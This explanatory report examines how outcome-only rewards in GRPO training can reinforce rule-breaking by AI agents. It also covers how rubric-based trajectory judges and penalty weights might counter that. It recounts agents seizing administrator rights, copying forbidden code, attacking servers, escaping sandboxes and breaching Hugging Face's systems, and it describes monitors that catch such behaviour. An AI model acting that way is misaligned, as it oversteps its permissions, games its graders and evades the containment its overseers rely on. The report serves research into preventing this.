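# Rubrics and language-model judges that reward AI agents for obeying rules throughout a task

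## How rewarding only the result can reinforce rule-breaking

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It runs commands, opens web pages and edits files, reading each result before choosing its next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Developers train agents in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. If the reward depends only on whether the task got done, an attempt that broke a rule can score higher than one that kept it. Rubric-based judges are a response to this problem. They are language models that read what an agent did and score it against written rules.

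A trajectory (also called a rollout, trace or transcript) is the record of one attempt at a task, from the first action through every tool result to the final output. A constraint is a rule about how the agent may do the task, such as staying within its permissions or stopping when told to. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

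An outcome grader is a program or model that scores only the end state or the final answer. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, runs a project's test suite on the agent's fix. OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, inspects files, settings and database contents after the agent has finished. Checks like these are fast, inexpensive and reproducible, and they let the agent solve the task in a way nobody foresaw. But they give the same mark to a fix the agent wrote and a fix it copied from somewhere it wasn't allowed to read.

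### How group-relative training works

What a reward does to the model depends on the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics, introduced. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, and a grader gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

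$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the average attempt at the same task. The update makes the attempt's text and actions more probable in future if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move these probabilities, and the original version penalizes drifting too far from a reference model, but neither feature changes the sign of the advantage.

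Because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the others in its group, a reward of 1 teaches the model nothing when every attempt earned 1. In the basic version, *DeepSeekMath* also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt, so good and bad steps are reinforced or discouraged together. Deciding which actions to reinforce is called credit assignment, and this version of GRPO barely attempts it. The paper also tests a variant that scores each reasoning step separately.

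The formula and its blind spot extend beyond math problems with a single written answer. *AgentMath* (2025) applied the formula to whole trajectories of an agent that uses tools. The reward is often binary. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 for anything else.

### A rewarded violation in numbers

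OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a security incident involving its agents describes a case from training. An agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a locally hosted social media site, but it couldn't set the time through the interface. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes eight attempts at this task. In two, it takes the administrator route and scores 1. In the other six, it stays within its permissions and scores 0, because no permitted action can set the time. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each rule-breaking attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each compliant attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

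The update makes the administrator route more likely and whatever the six compliant attempts did less likely. Some of those six may have posted with the wrong time and claimed success, and discouraging that does no harm. Others may have stopped and explained that the interface could not do what the task required. This safe stop is probably the best available response to an impossible request, but the update discourages it as much as the false claim.

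How strongly training reinforces rule-breaking depends on how many attempts break the rule. If a share $p$ of the group breaks it and only those attempts score 1, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each compliant attempt gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Rule-breaking attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each violator | Advantage of each compliant attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
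| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A violator gets the strongest reinforcement when it is the only one in its group, because advantages are divided by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this side effect: questions that nearly every attempt gets right, or nearly every attempt gets wrong, have a small standard deviation and so produce large advantages. When seven of the eight attempts break the rule, the largest effect is the penalty on the one that still complies. When all eight break it, the group gives no signal, so training doesn't change the habit.

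If no attempt breaks the rule, as in the top row, nothing gets reinforced. The chance that at least one attempt breaks it depends on the model and the size of the group. If each attempt has a 2% chance of violating the rule, a group of eight contains at least one violation about 15% of the time. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and at that group size the chance is about 73%. A single success among 64 attempts would have an advantage of nearly +8.

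Models sometimes break rules without being told to. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li (2025) tested 12 models on 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Some versions of the scenarios ordered the model to achieve the result, and others only applied pressure. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or above. The benchmark measured how these 2025 models behaved under pressure, so it does not show how training affected them, but it does suggest that a first violation need not be rare.

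Outcome rewards favour rule-breaking only when it succeeds more often than compliance. Suppose the interface in the example did allow the time to be set, with some difficulty, and that two attempts break the rule and succeed, two comply and succeed, and four comply and fail. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four successes each get +1 and the four failures each get −1. Violators now average +1 and compliant attempts −0.33. The gap is smaller than before, but it remains because breaking the rule still works more often. If compliance worked equally often, the gap would vanish, and if it worked more often, training would favour compliance.

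The gap is therefore widest on tasks that are impossible or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says that, at the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI unintentionally gave one of its agents an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files stored online in an environment that blocked internet access. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried, unsuccessfully, to get internet access by attacking an internal server.

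### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied the code into its submission and earned a positive reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning beforehand, in which it wondered whether this was allowed and then decided, "We just need solve. Fine."

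To find out how common such behaviour was, OpenAI reviewed millions of trajectories from past training and evaluation runs. Its monitors examined the agents' actions, final outputs and chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. In one training run, which contributed to the model most responsible for the July 2026 incident, the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose over the part of the run that OpenAI plotted. Most of this probing consisted of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided.

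This pattern matches what the eight-attempt arithmetic predicts, and together with the individual cases it is fairly good evidence that reward was reinforcing the behaviour. But other processes could produce the same curve. A model that becomes more capable and persistent during training will get further into its environment before giving up, whether or not probing is rewarded. The mix of tasks, or the number of broken ones, may also have changed during training. OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its monitor, specifically to catch more of what happened in July. Greater sensitivity alone would not create a trend, but a monitor tuned to the mature forms of a behaviour could miss its early forms and make the rise look steeper. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second run on the same tasks in which probing earned no reward, which a review of old records cannot provide.

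In the run that OpenAI examined, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. All these counts also depend on which shortcuts count as cheating. OpenAI notes that most cheating amounts to finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

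### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit and prove it by retrieving hidden data called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through an internal package server and had internet access from July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and it disclosed this the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack.

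It is uncertain whether rewarding violations in training led to this attack. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to the main model's readiness to use similar techniques. The attack happened during an evaluation, which measures a model without training it, so any influence of reward must have come from earlier training runs. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, so their report cannot settle the question.

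There were also more immediate causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the board and join in. Agents on the board also influenced one another. One had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. OpenAI also ran the test without several safeguards that it uses in its products. In later experiments, using the production system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the software around the model cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Because these changes had such a large effect, the reward history is unlikely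 to be the whole explanation.

The attack earned the agents no extra reward. OpenAI's grader for this test checked only the flag, and the agents had already worked out how to derive flags without solving their tasks. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags, and Wijk and colleagues judge that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. I would expect a model trained against graders to be preoccupied with them, so I would not rule out reward as a contributor, but the evidence falls well short of showing that reward was enough to cause the attack.

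Developers propose scoring how an agent completes a task as well as the result. They keep the outcome grader and add a second language model that reads the trajectory against a rubric, a written list of separately scored criteria. Its judgment of whether the agent obeyed the constraints counts toward the reward, so an attempt in which the agent seizes administrator rights no longer necessarily scores higher than one in which it stops and reports that the interface cannot set the time. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess "not only whether a task was completed, but how".

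## What a trajectory judge is and what it scores

A trajectory judge is a language model that scores an agent's conduct against a rubric. Besides the trajectory and the rubric, it needs the task, the agent's instructions and a statement of what the agent may do, because a command that breaks the rules in one task can be routine in another. The judge gives a verdict on each rubric item, usually pass or fail, and the developer can require it to cite the step that decided the verdict. A program combines the verdicts into a compliance score, which is the part of the reward that reflects conduct.

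OpenAI already uses graders of this general type. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a commentary by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines them as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which then inform the reward. Such graders can score anything from accuracy to politeness. In this report, a trajectory judge is a grader whose rubric is about how the agent behaved.

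### How it differs from other graders and from monitors

An outcome grader for the social media task would read the post and check that its "updated" time has the required value. A language model that does this check is not a trajectory judge if it sees only the finished post. Extra checks of the end state can catch some violations. The agent in OpenAI's example became administrator by overwriting `/etc/sudoers.d`, which holds rules about who may act as administrator on a Linux machine, and a program could compare those settings with a clean copy afterwards. But the developer has to think of that check in advance, and an agent that restores the settings would pass it.

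A coded check of the action log is a program that searches the agent's recorded commands for forbidden patterns. It costs little to run, gives the same answer every time and is unaffected by persuasive text. It is probably the better tool for a rule such as "write only inside this folder", but it works badly when a rule depends on meaning or context. A search for `sudo`, the usual command for acting as administrator, could miss the decisive step in OpenAI's example, because the agent made the change through a browser that already had full privileges. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark with 25 types of rule that a program can check. A model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

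A process reward model scores individual steps, typically by how much they contribute to a correct solution. Researchers have used such models for mathematical reasoning, where progress and good conduct rarely conflict. They do conflict in the social media task, because the agent makes the task solvable by discovering that the browser has full privileges. A model that scores progress could reward that discovery before the agent had changed the time. A judge can also score individual steps, but it would score this one for compliance.

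A monitor may use the same model and read the same trajectory as a judge, but its output goes to people instead of into the reward. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. In September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

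An alert like that can stop a training run, but it doesn't change the reward for attempts the algorithm has already learned from. A judge can lower the reward for an attack on someone else's server without anyone finding out that the attack took place. Neither prevents the action itself, but the "auto-review" mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, can. In this mode, another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm.

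### Turning a rule into a rubric item

If a rubric's only criterion is "the agent stayed within its permissions", the judge has to decide what the permissions were, whether a failed attempt counts as a breach, and whether the user's vague encouragement amounted to consent. It may decide these points differently from one trajectory to the next, and the reward will then vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. Whoever writes the rubric can settle them beforehand by specifying when the rule applies, what evidence counts, who could authorise an exception, and how severe a breach is.

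Many rules apply only in certain situations. If nobody tells the agent to stop, the judge should mark a rule about obeying stop instructions "not applicable". Counting it as a pass would give the agent credit for obedience it never had to show.

The most useful evidence is a tool call and its result. The agent's own summary is weaker evidence because the agent can leave out a breach. The rubric's author must also decide whether unsuccessful attempts count. In the impossible spreadsheet task of May 2026, for example, the agent's attack on an internal server failed. If only successful breaches counted, a judge would pass that trajectory, and the compliance score would not discourage the agent from attacking again.

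An exception to a rule needs a named source and has to come before the act. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent accepted another agent's go-ahead as authorisation, and a judge might make the same mistake if its rubric doesn't specify who can give permission. Who can give it may differ from rule to rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has moved the rule on controlling side effects to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A judge therefore can't tell whether a side effect was a breach without seeing what the user said.

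Severity matters because pass-or-fail verdicts treat minor and serious breaches the same. An agent that opens a settings file it should not have read has done less harm than one that rewrites the file to give itself administrator rights. OpenAI applies a similar distinction to whole training runs, using severity thresholds to decide whether to contain misbehaviour immediately, mitigate it during training or deal with it before the next run.

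Mehta and colleagues aim for the smallest rubric items that are still meaningful. They found that following the usual advice to test one thing per item too literally degrades the signal. Suppose a rubric replaced "the agent used only its own account" with ten items, one for each of ten commands. An agent that used nine commands properly and took over the machine with the tenth would pass 90% of the items.

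Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI also include the correct answer in any rubric item about a fact, so that the judge can verify it without relying on memory. For a permission rule, the equivalent is a list of the accounts, folders and websites the agent may use.

Before using a rubric item, its author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One item that told a poet to "avoid alliteration" failed because the judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the author narrowed the item to repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. To test an item about a stop instruction in the same way, the author would take a trajectory in which the agent stopped, add one more command by the agent after the instruction, and check whether the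 judge changes its verdict.

### A rubric for the social media task

OpenAI quotes only the line of the task that specifies the "updated" time, so the following rubric is illustrative. It assumes the developer gave the agent an ordinary account on the site, told it to work through the site's interface, and let the user send messages while it worked.

| Item | When it applies | What counts as a breach | Who can authorise an exception | Severity |
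|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent uses only the rights of its site account | Always | Any attempt to gain or use wider rights, successful or not, even if the software allows it | User or developer, before the act | Critical |
| 2. It changes nothing except the requested post | Always | A tool call that alters system files, running programs or other people's posts | User or developer, by naming what the agent may change | High |
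| 3. It stops when told to | Once a stop message from the user or developer reaches it | Any later tool call, unless the stop message requests it | User or developer, in a new message | Critical |
| 4. It stops or asks for help if no permitted method can set the time | Once the permitted methods have failed | Turning to forbidden methods, or finishing without saying that the time is wrong | Nobody | Medium |
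| 5. It reports truthfully what it did | Always | A final message that conflicts with the tool results or omits a breach | Nobody | High |

An attempt that takes the administrator route and reports only success fails items 1, 2, 4 and 5. An attempt that publishes the post with the wrong time and claims success passes items 1 and 2 but fails 4 and 5. An attempt that stops and explains the problem passes all four. The outcome grader gave the last two attempts the same score of 0, but the rubric distinguishes them.

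The administrator route fails several rubric items for what is nearly a single act. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026), a method in which a language model writes the rubrics, requires that the parts of a rubric not overlap in meaning and checks for this automatically. Someone writing a compliance rubric might keep some overlap on purpose, but the overlap multiplies the penalty.

Item 3 is deliberately strict. If an agent is stopped halfway through changing a database, item 3 forbids even a command needed to leave the database in working order, unless the person who stopped the agent asks for it. A looser version could allow steps needed for a safe shutdown, but agents could then describe other work as part of the shutdown. The strict version has almost no downside here, because halting halfway through a social media post does little damage. Either version affects training only if some attempts include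 a stop message, which the developer has to build into the tasks.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent makes itself administrator, changes the time and then restores the original settings. The machine ends up in the same state as if the agent had used a legitimate method, but the agent still fails items 1 and 2, because they concern what it did along the way. If restoring the settings cancelled the breach, training would reward agents for breaking rules and then undoing the changes. But repair should earn some credit, because otherwise an agent that breaks a rule by accident gains nothing by undoing the damage. The rubric still counts the breach but lets the agent pass item 5 if it reports what happened. A rubric's author could also lower the severity of a breach that the agent both reverses and reports.

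A rule that the agent never read is harder to handle. Suppose the site's help page forbids backdating posts, and the agent backdates one without opening the page. If some other attempts in the group opened the page and then didn't backdate the post, they score higher, and training encourages the agent to look for rules first. If no attempt opened it, training can still discourage backdating on this site, but the agent can't connect the penalty with a rule. A reasonable compromise is to apply the item only if the agent read the rule or saw something that pointed to it, such as a link to the site's policy.

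Some acts should count as breaches even when no written rule forbids them. The line of the task that OpenAI quotes does not forbid taking administrator rights, yet OpenAI treats the agent's behaviour as out of scope, and few people would disagree. Surge AI has a procedure that helps identify such breaches. Before writing any rubric items, its writers read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Someone who did that for this task would be unlikely to conclude that the user wanted the post published even if it meant compromising the machine's security settings.

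The opposite error is to penalize an agent for a clever solution that the rules allow. Suppose the site has a documented import function that lets any user upload old posts with their original dates, and the agent uses it to set the required time. That attempt passes every item in the rubric. A judge with a vaguer item, such as "the agent used no workarounds", would probably fail it and so discourage similar shortcuts. Developers often want such shortcuts, which OpenAI says makes the boundary "difficult to draw during training".

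Software permissions don't reliably show where that boundary lies. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for an internal package server so that they could install software. In May 2026 the agents used those credentials to build a message board, without exploiting any vulnerability. The browser in the social media task also had full privileges when the agent found it. In both cases a judge could reason that the agent had only used access it already had. Item 1 avoids this because it refers only to the site account, regardless of what else the software permits. But someone has to write down what each kind of access is for in every training task, or the judge has to guess.

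### Experiments that train on rubrics

Several groups have trained models on rubric scores from language-model judges, mostly to make the models more capable. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at the data company Scale AI. They used 3,000 tasks in which an agent works with databases, calendars, email and similar services. Each task had its own rubric of essential and optional items. After each attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, marked every item pass or fail based on the agent's tool calls and outputs. The reward was the fraction of essential items passed, so three out of five earned 0.6. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on these rewards.

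On a separate benchmark called MCP Atlas, the share of tasks on which the model scored at least 0.50 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, and the share on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Dumitru and colleagues attribute much of this to partial credit. More than 85% of trajectories didn't fully solve their task, and a reward for complete success alone would have given all of them zero. Partial credit usually gives attempts in the same group different rewards, and GRPO learns from those differences.

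The results compare the model before and after training, but no run used an outcome-only reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from practice on relevant tasks. Scale AI also produced the training data and offers it to customers, so independent replication would be useful.

The rubrics included items about both the process and the result, and the process items concerned competence. In one sample task, the agent had to find customer feedback ratings but searched a set of stock-market tools. It then reported that billing tickets had fallen by 100%, although 15 had arrived in November. The agent did poor work but broke no rule. Dumitru and colleagues also say that the model learned "when to stop", meaning that it learned to declare a task finished instead of running into the limit on steps. They didn't test the separate skill of obeying a person who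 interrupts the task.

Surge AI's work has two parts, and only one involves trajectories. The other, ComplexConstraints, consists of single prompts with demanding instructions about the answer, such as scheduling problems with many conditions. Its judge scores only the response, so it is closer to an outcome grader than to a trajectory judge. The training set has 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written rubric items. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this set raised the average share of items it passed on held-out prompts by 15.5 percentage points.

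CoreCraft is a simulated company in which agents carry out tasks with many steps, scored with rubrics written by experts. After training there, a model improved on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. It gained 7.4 points on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, 4.5 on a function-calling benchmark, and 6.8 on Toolathlon, which has long tasks with many tools. These gains make it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one rubric.

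An analysis of 12 models on 150 CoreCraft tasks suggests what those rubrics captured. It grouped the agents' failures into tool use, planning, adaptability, keeping to the facts and common sense. In one typical failure, an agent searched for "Vortex Labs", got no results because the system had stored the name without a space, and gave up. None of the five groups covers exceeding permissions or ignoring a stop instruction.

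The reward formula that Mehta and colleagues use separates required items, bonus items, and items that can only incur a penalty. An item that checks whether the agent obeyed a constraint would fit naturally in the penalty group, where the agent would earn nothing for keeping the rule but would lose reward for breaking it.

### When a model writes the rubric

Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of tasks takes a lot of expert time. Ding's AdaRubric has a language model write one for each type of task and reuses it for later attempts. By default, the rubric has five dimensions, each with a weight and a description of what scores from 1 to 5 look like. In a separate call, the model scores every step on every dimension and estimates how relevant the step is to that dimension. AdaRubric uses these scores to select pairs of better and worse attempts, rather than directly as a reward. Direct Preference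 Optimization (DPO) then trains a model to favour the better attempt in each pair.

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, AdaRubric's scores correlated at 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 without a rubric. Using AdaRubric to choose the training pairs raised a small agent's success rate from 12.3% to 27.8%, while pairs chosen by Prometheus, an earlier judge model, raised it to 21.0%. When Ding replaced the tailored rubrics with a fixed, generic one, the success rate reached only 19.1%, which is decent evidence that a rubric's content affects what the agent learns.

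AdaRubric derives its dimensions from what counts as success at the task, so they may not cover compliance with rules. Ding writes that a debugging agent should be judged on correctness and error handling, "not on Fluency or Safety". For software repairs, the model chose understanding the issue, navigating the code, correctness, test coverage and keeping the change small. The last might catch an agent that altered files unnecessarily, but none would catch one that copied the answer from a forbidden source. A developer who wanted compliance items would have to give the model the constraints explicitly.

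Averaging can also hide a breach. If one step out of 100 scores 1 for compliance and the rest score 5, the equal-weight average is 4.96. Ding suggests either setting a minimum for each dimension, so that an excellent score on one can't make up for a terrible score on another, or using the lowest step score instead of the average. Ding recommends the lowest score for safety-critical tasks where any failed step is disqualifying. Only that method would reveal the bad step in this example, because the compliance average is close to perfect.

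The main results from Scale AI, Surge AI and AdaRubric measure completed tasks, rubric items passed or agreement with human ratings, not how often agents break rules. They show that judges can read long trajectories well enough to provide a useful training signal, which any compliance judge would also need to do. But an agent could improve on all these measures while breaking more rules, if breaking them helped it finish. To test whether compliance items reduce violations, researchers would have to train one agent with them and another without, then count violations on tasks like Li's, where a performance target conflicts with a constraint. They would also need to count with a different grader from the one used in training, since an agent may learn to satisfy that one.

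### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI says it does train models on conduct. It is expanding graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which is close to item 4 in the rubric above. It is also building training tasks that teach models to stay within their original permissions after they come across new tools, exposed credentials or persuasive messages from other agents.

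Its technical report adds that OpenAI is integrating "alignment reward models", which identify and discourage unsafe or misaligned behaviour, across its reinforcement learning. It also wants to improve their coverage, sensitivity and consistency. OpenAI presents this as wider use of existing techniques, so some training before the July incident probably included graders of this kind. It doesn't say which runs or tasks had them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the graders failed to detect the rule-breaking or weren't applied to it.

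In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding exploits, clean up their training tasks and tune graders to penalise models that try to hack the training environment. OpenAI expects to revise these recommendations.

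OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. OpenAI therefore doesn't think its graders make containment unnecessary.

OpenAI measures conduct separately from task success. *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations of whether agents circumvent restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. During training, OpenAI also tracks how often monitors flag misalignment, and uses the trend to investigate causes and decide whether to continue a run. These measurements reflect compliance much more closely than a pass rate does, but they describe the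 combined effect of everything that went into a model. To isolate the graders' contribution, OpenAI would also have to train a comparable model without them.

Models may also behave differently in real use than in tests. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

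The August technical report and accompanying post do not give a rubric for these graders, the weight of their scores in the reward, their error rates or a comparison of training with and without them. An outside assessment may reveal some of this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will have access to relevant training data and records of interventions, and it plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

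## How the compliance score enters the reward

After a judge scores an attempt for compliance, the developer has to combine that score with the outcome grader's. GRPO computes advantages only from how the combined rewards in a group compare with one another, so even a large penalty can leave the advantages unchanged.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest way is to subtract a penalty. Let $r$ be the task reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $v$ be 1 if the judge reports a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The combined reward is

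$$R = r - \lambda v$$

where the penalty weight λ sets how much a violation costs. A developer who wants to distinguish minor breaches from serious ones can let $v$ take values between 0 and 1.

Another option is to set the reward to zero whenever the judge flags a violation. This needs no penalty weight, and no amount of task success can make up for a violation. But a failed attempt already scores zero, so zeroing doesn't penalize a violation that doesn't lead to success. In the impossible spreadsheet task, zeroing would give the agent whose attack failed the same score as one that never attacked anything, whereas subtraction would give the failed attacker −λ.

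The remaining option comes from constrained reinforcement learning, a field older than today's language-model agents. The developer sets a cap on violations and looks for the highest task reward that respects it. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, pose the problem this way for rules written in ordinary language:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le B$$

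Here π is the policy (the agent's way of choosing actions), $J_R$ is its expected reward, $J_C$ is its average violation rate, and $B$ is the cap. Algorithms for this problem commonly turn the cap back into a penalty and adjust λ during training. They raise λ while the violation rate is above the cap and lower it, though never below zero, while the rate is under the cap.

The developer then sets a cap on the violation rate, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. But the cap applies to the average across all attempts. Suppose 2% of the training tasks can't be completed without breaking a rule, and the agent breaks a rule in every attempt at those tasks and in no other attempt. Its overall violation rate is 2%, so it meets a cap of 2%. A separate cap for those tasks would prevent this, but only if the developer knows which tasks they are.

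Adjusting λ can also overshoot in both directions. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) tested PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts λ, on 12 simulated control tasks. Although the algorithm was given the true cost of every step, its average cost still ended above the limit on five tasks. The paper notes that such methods are known to oscillate around the limit.

### A perfect judge and the eight attempts

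Suppose for now that a judge checks only whether the agent exceeded its account's rights. It reads all eight attempts at the impossible social media task and reports only the two administrator takeovers. Real judges make mistakes, and developers may check only a sample of attempts, but assuming a perfect judge that reads every attempt isolates the effect of λ.

| λ | Reward of each violator | Reward of each compliant attempt | Standard deviation | Advantage of each violator | Advantage of each compliant attempt |
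|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.217 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.217 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 10 | −9 | 0 | 3.897 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

At λ = 0.5 the violators still outscore everyone else. The penalty halves both the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the violators' advantage to exactly +1.73. Training therefore reinforces rule-breaking as strongly as it would without a judge, even though the judge detected every breach.

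At λ = 1 every reward is 0, so the group provides no training signal. Setting a violator's reward to zero has the same result here, because it also lowers that reward from 1 to 0. At λ = 1.5 the signs reverse, and training discourages the administrator route. Raising λ further changes nothing, so the effect in this group depends only on whether λ is below, equal to, or above 1.

With a different normalisation, the penalty would reduce the violators' advantage gradually. If the algorithm subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, λ = 0.5 would cut their advantage from 0.75 to 0.375. Standardising the task reward and the violation score separately, then combining them, would give an advantage of 1.73 × (1 − λ), or 0.87 at λ = 0.5. In both cases the advantage becomes negative only when λ exceeds 1, so a weak penalty would still be insufficient.

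The size of λ matters more when some attempts succeed without breaking the rule. In the solvable version of the task, two attempts break the rule and succeed, two comply and succeed, and four comply and fail.

| λ | Advantage of each violator | Advantage of each compliant success | Advantage of each compliant failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
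| 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1.5 | −1.15 | +1.61 | −0.23 |

The violators' advantage now turns negative when λ exceeds 2/3, because the compliant successes raise the mean. A penalty of 0.8 would therefore discourage rule-breaking on this task but reinforce it on the impossible one. Tuning λ on ordinary tasks could easily produce a value that is too low for impossible tasks, where the penalty matters most.

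A very large λ is also a problem. Suppose one attempt breaks the rule and succeeds, three comply and succeed, and four comply and fail. With λ = 1.5, each compliant success gets +1.24 and each failure gets −0.56. With λ = 10, each compliant success gets +0.56 and each failure gets +0.24. The one large penalty pulls the mean below zero, so training encourages the failures too, and the gap between succeeding and failing shrinks from 1.80 to 0.32. An agent trained this way would learn to avoid the violation but learn much less about the task. A penalty moderately larger than the task reward avoids both problems.

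### How averaging can hide a serious breach

These calculations assume that a breach changes the compliance score by a full point. If the score is an average over many rubric items, a breach changes it much less. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, train tool-using agents without any check of task success. Their reward depends only on the number of applicable rubric items that an attempt passes, $p$, and fails, $f$:

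$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

Suppose 20 items apply. An attempt that leaks a password but passes the other 19 items scores 0.9. An attempt that keeps the password secret but fails two trivial items scores 0.8, so GRPO favours the one that leaked the password. A more thorough rubric makes this worse, because with 100 items the leak lowers the score by only 0.02.

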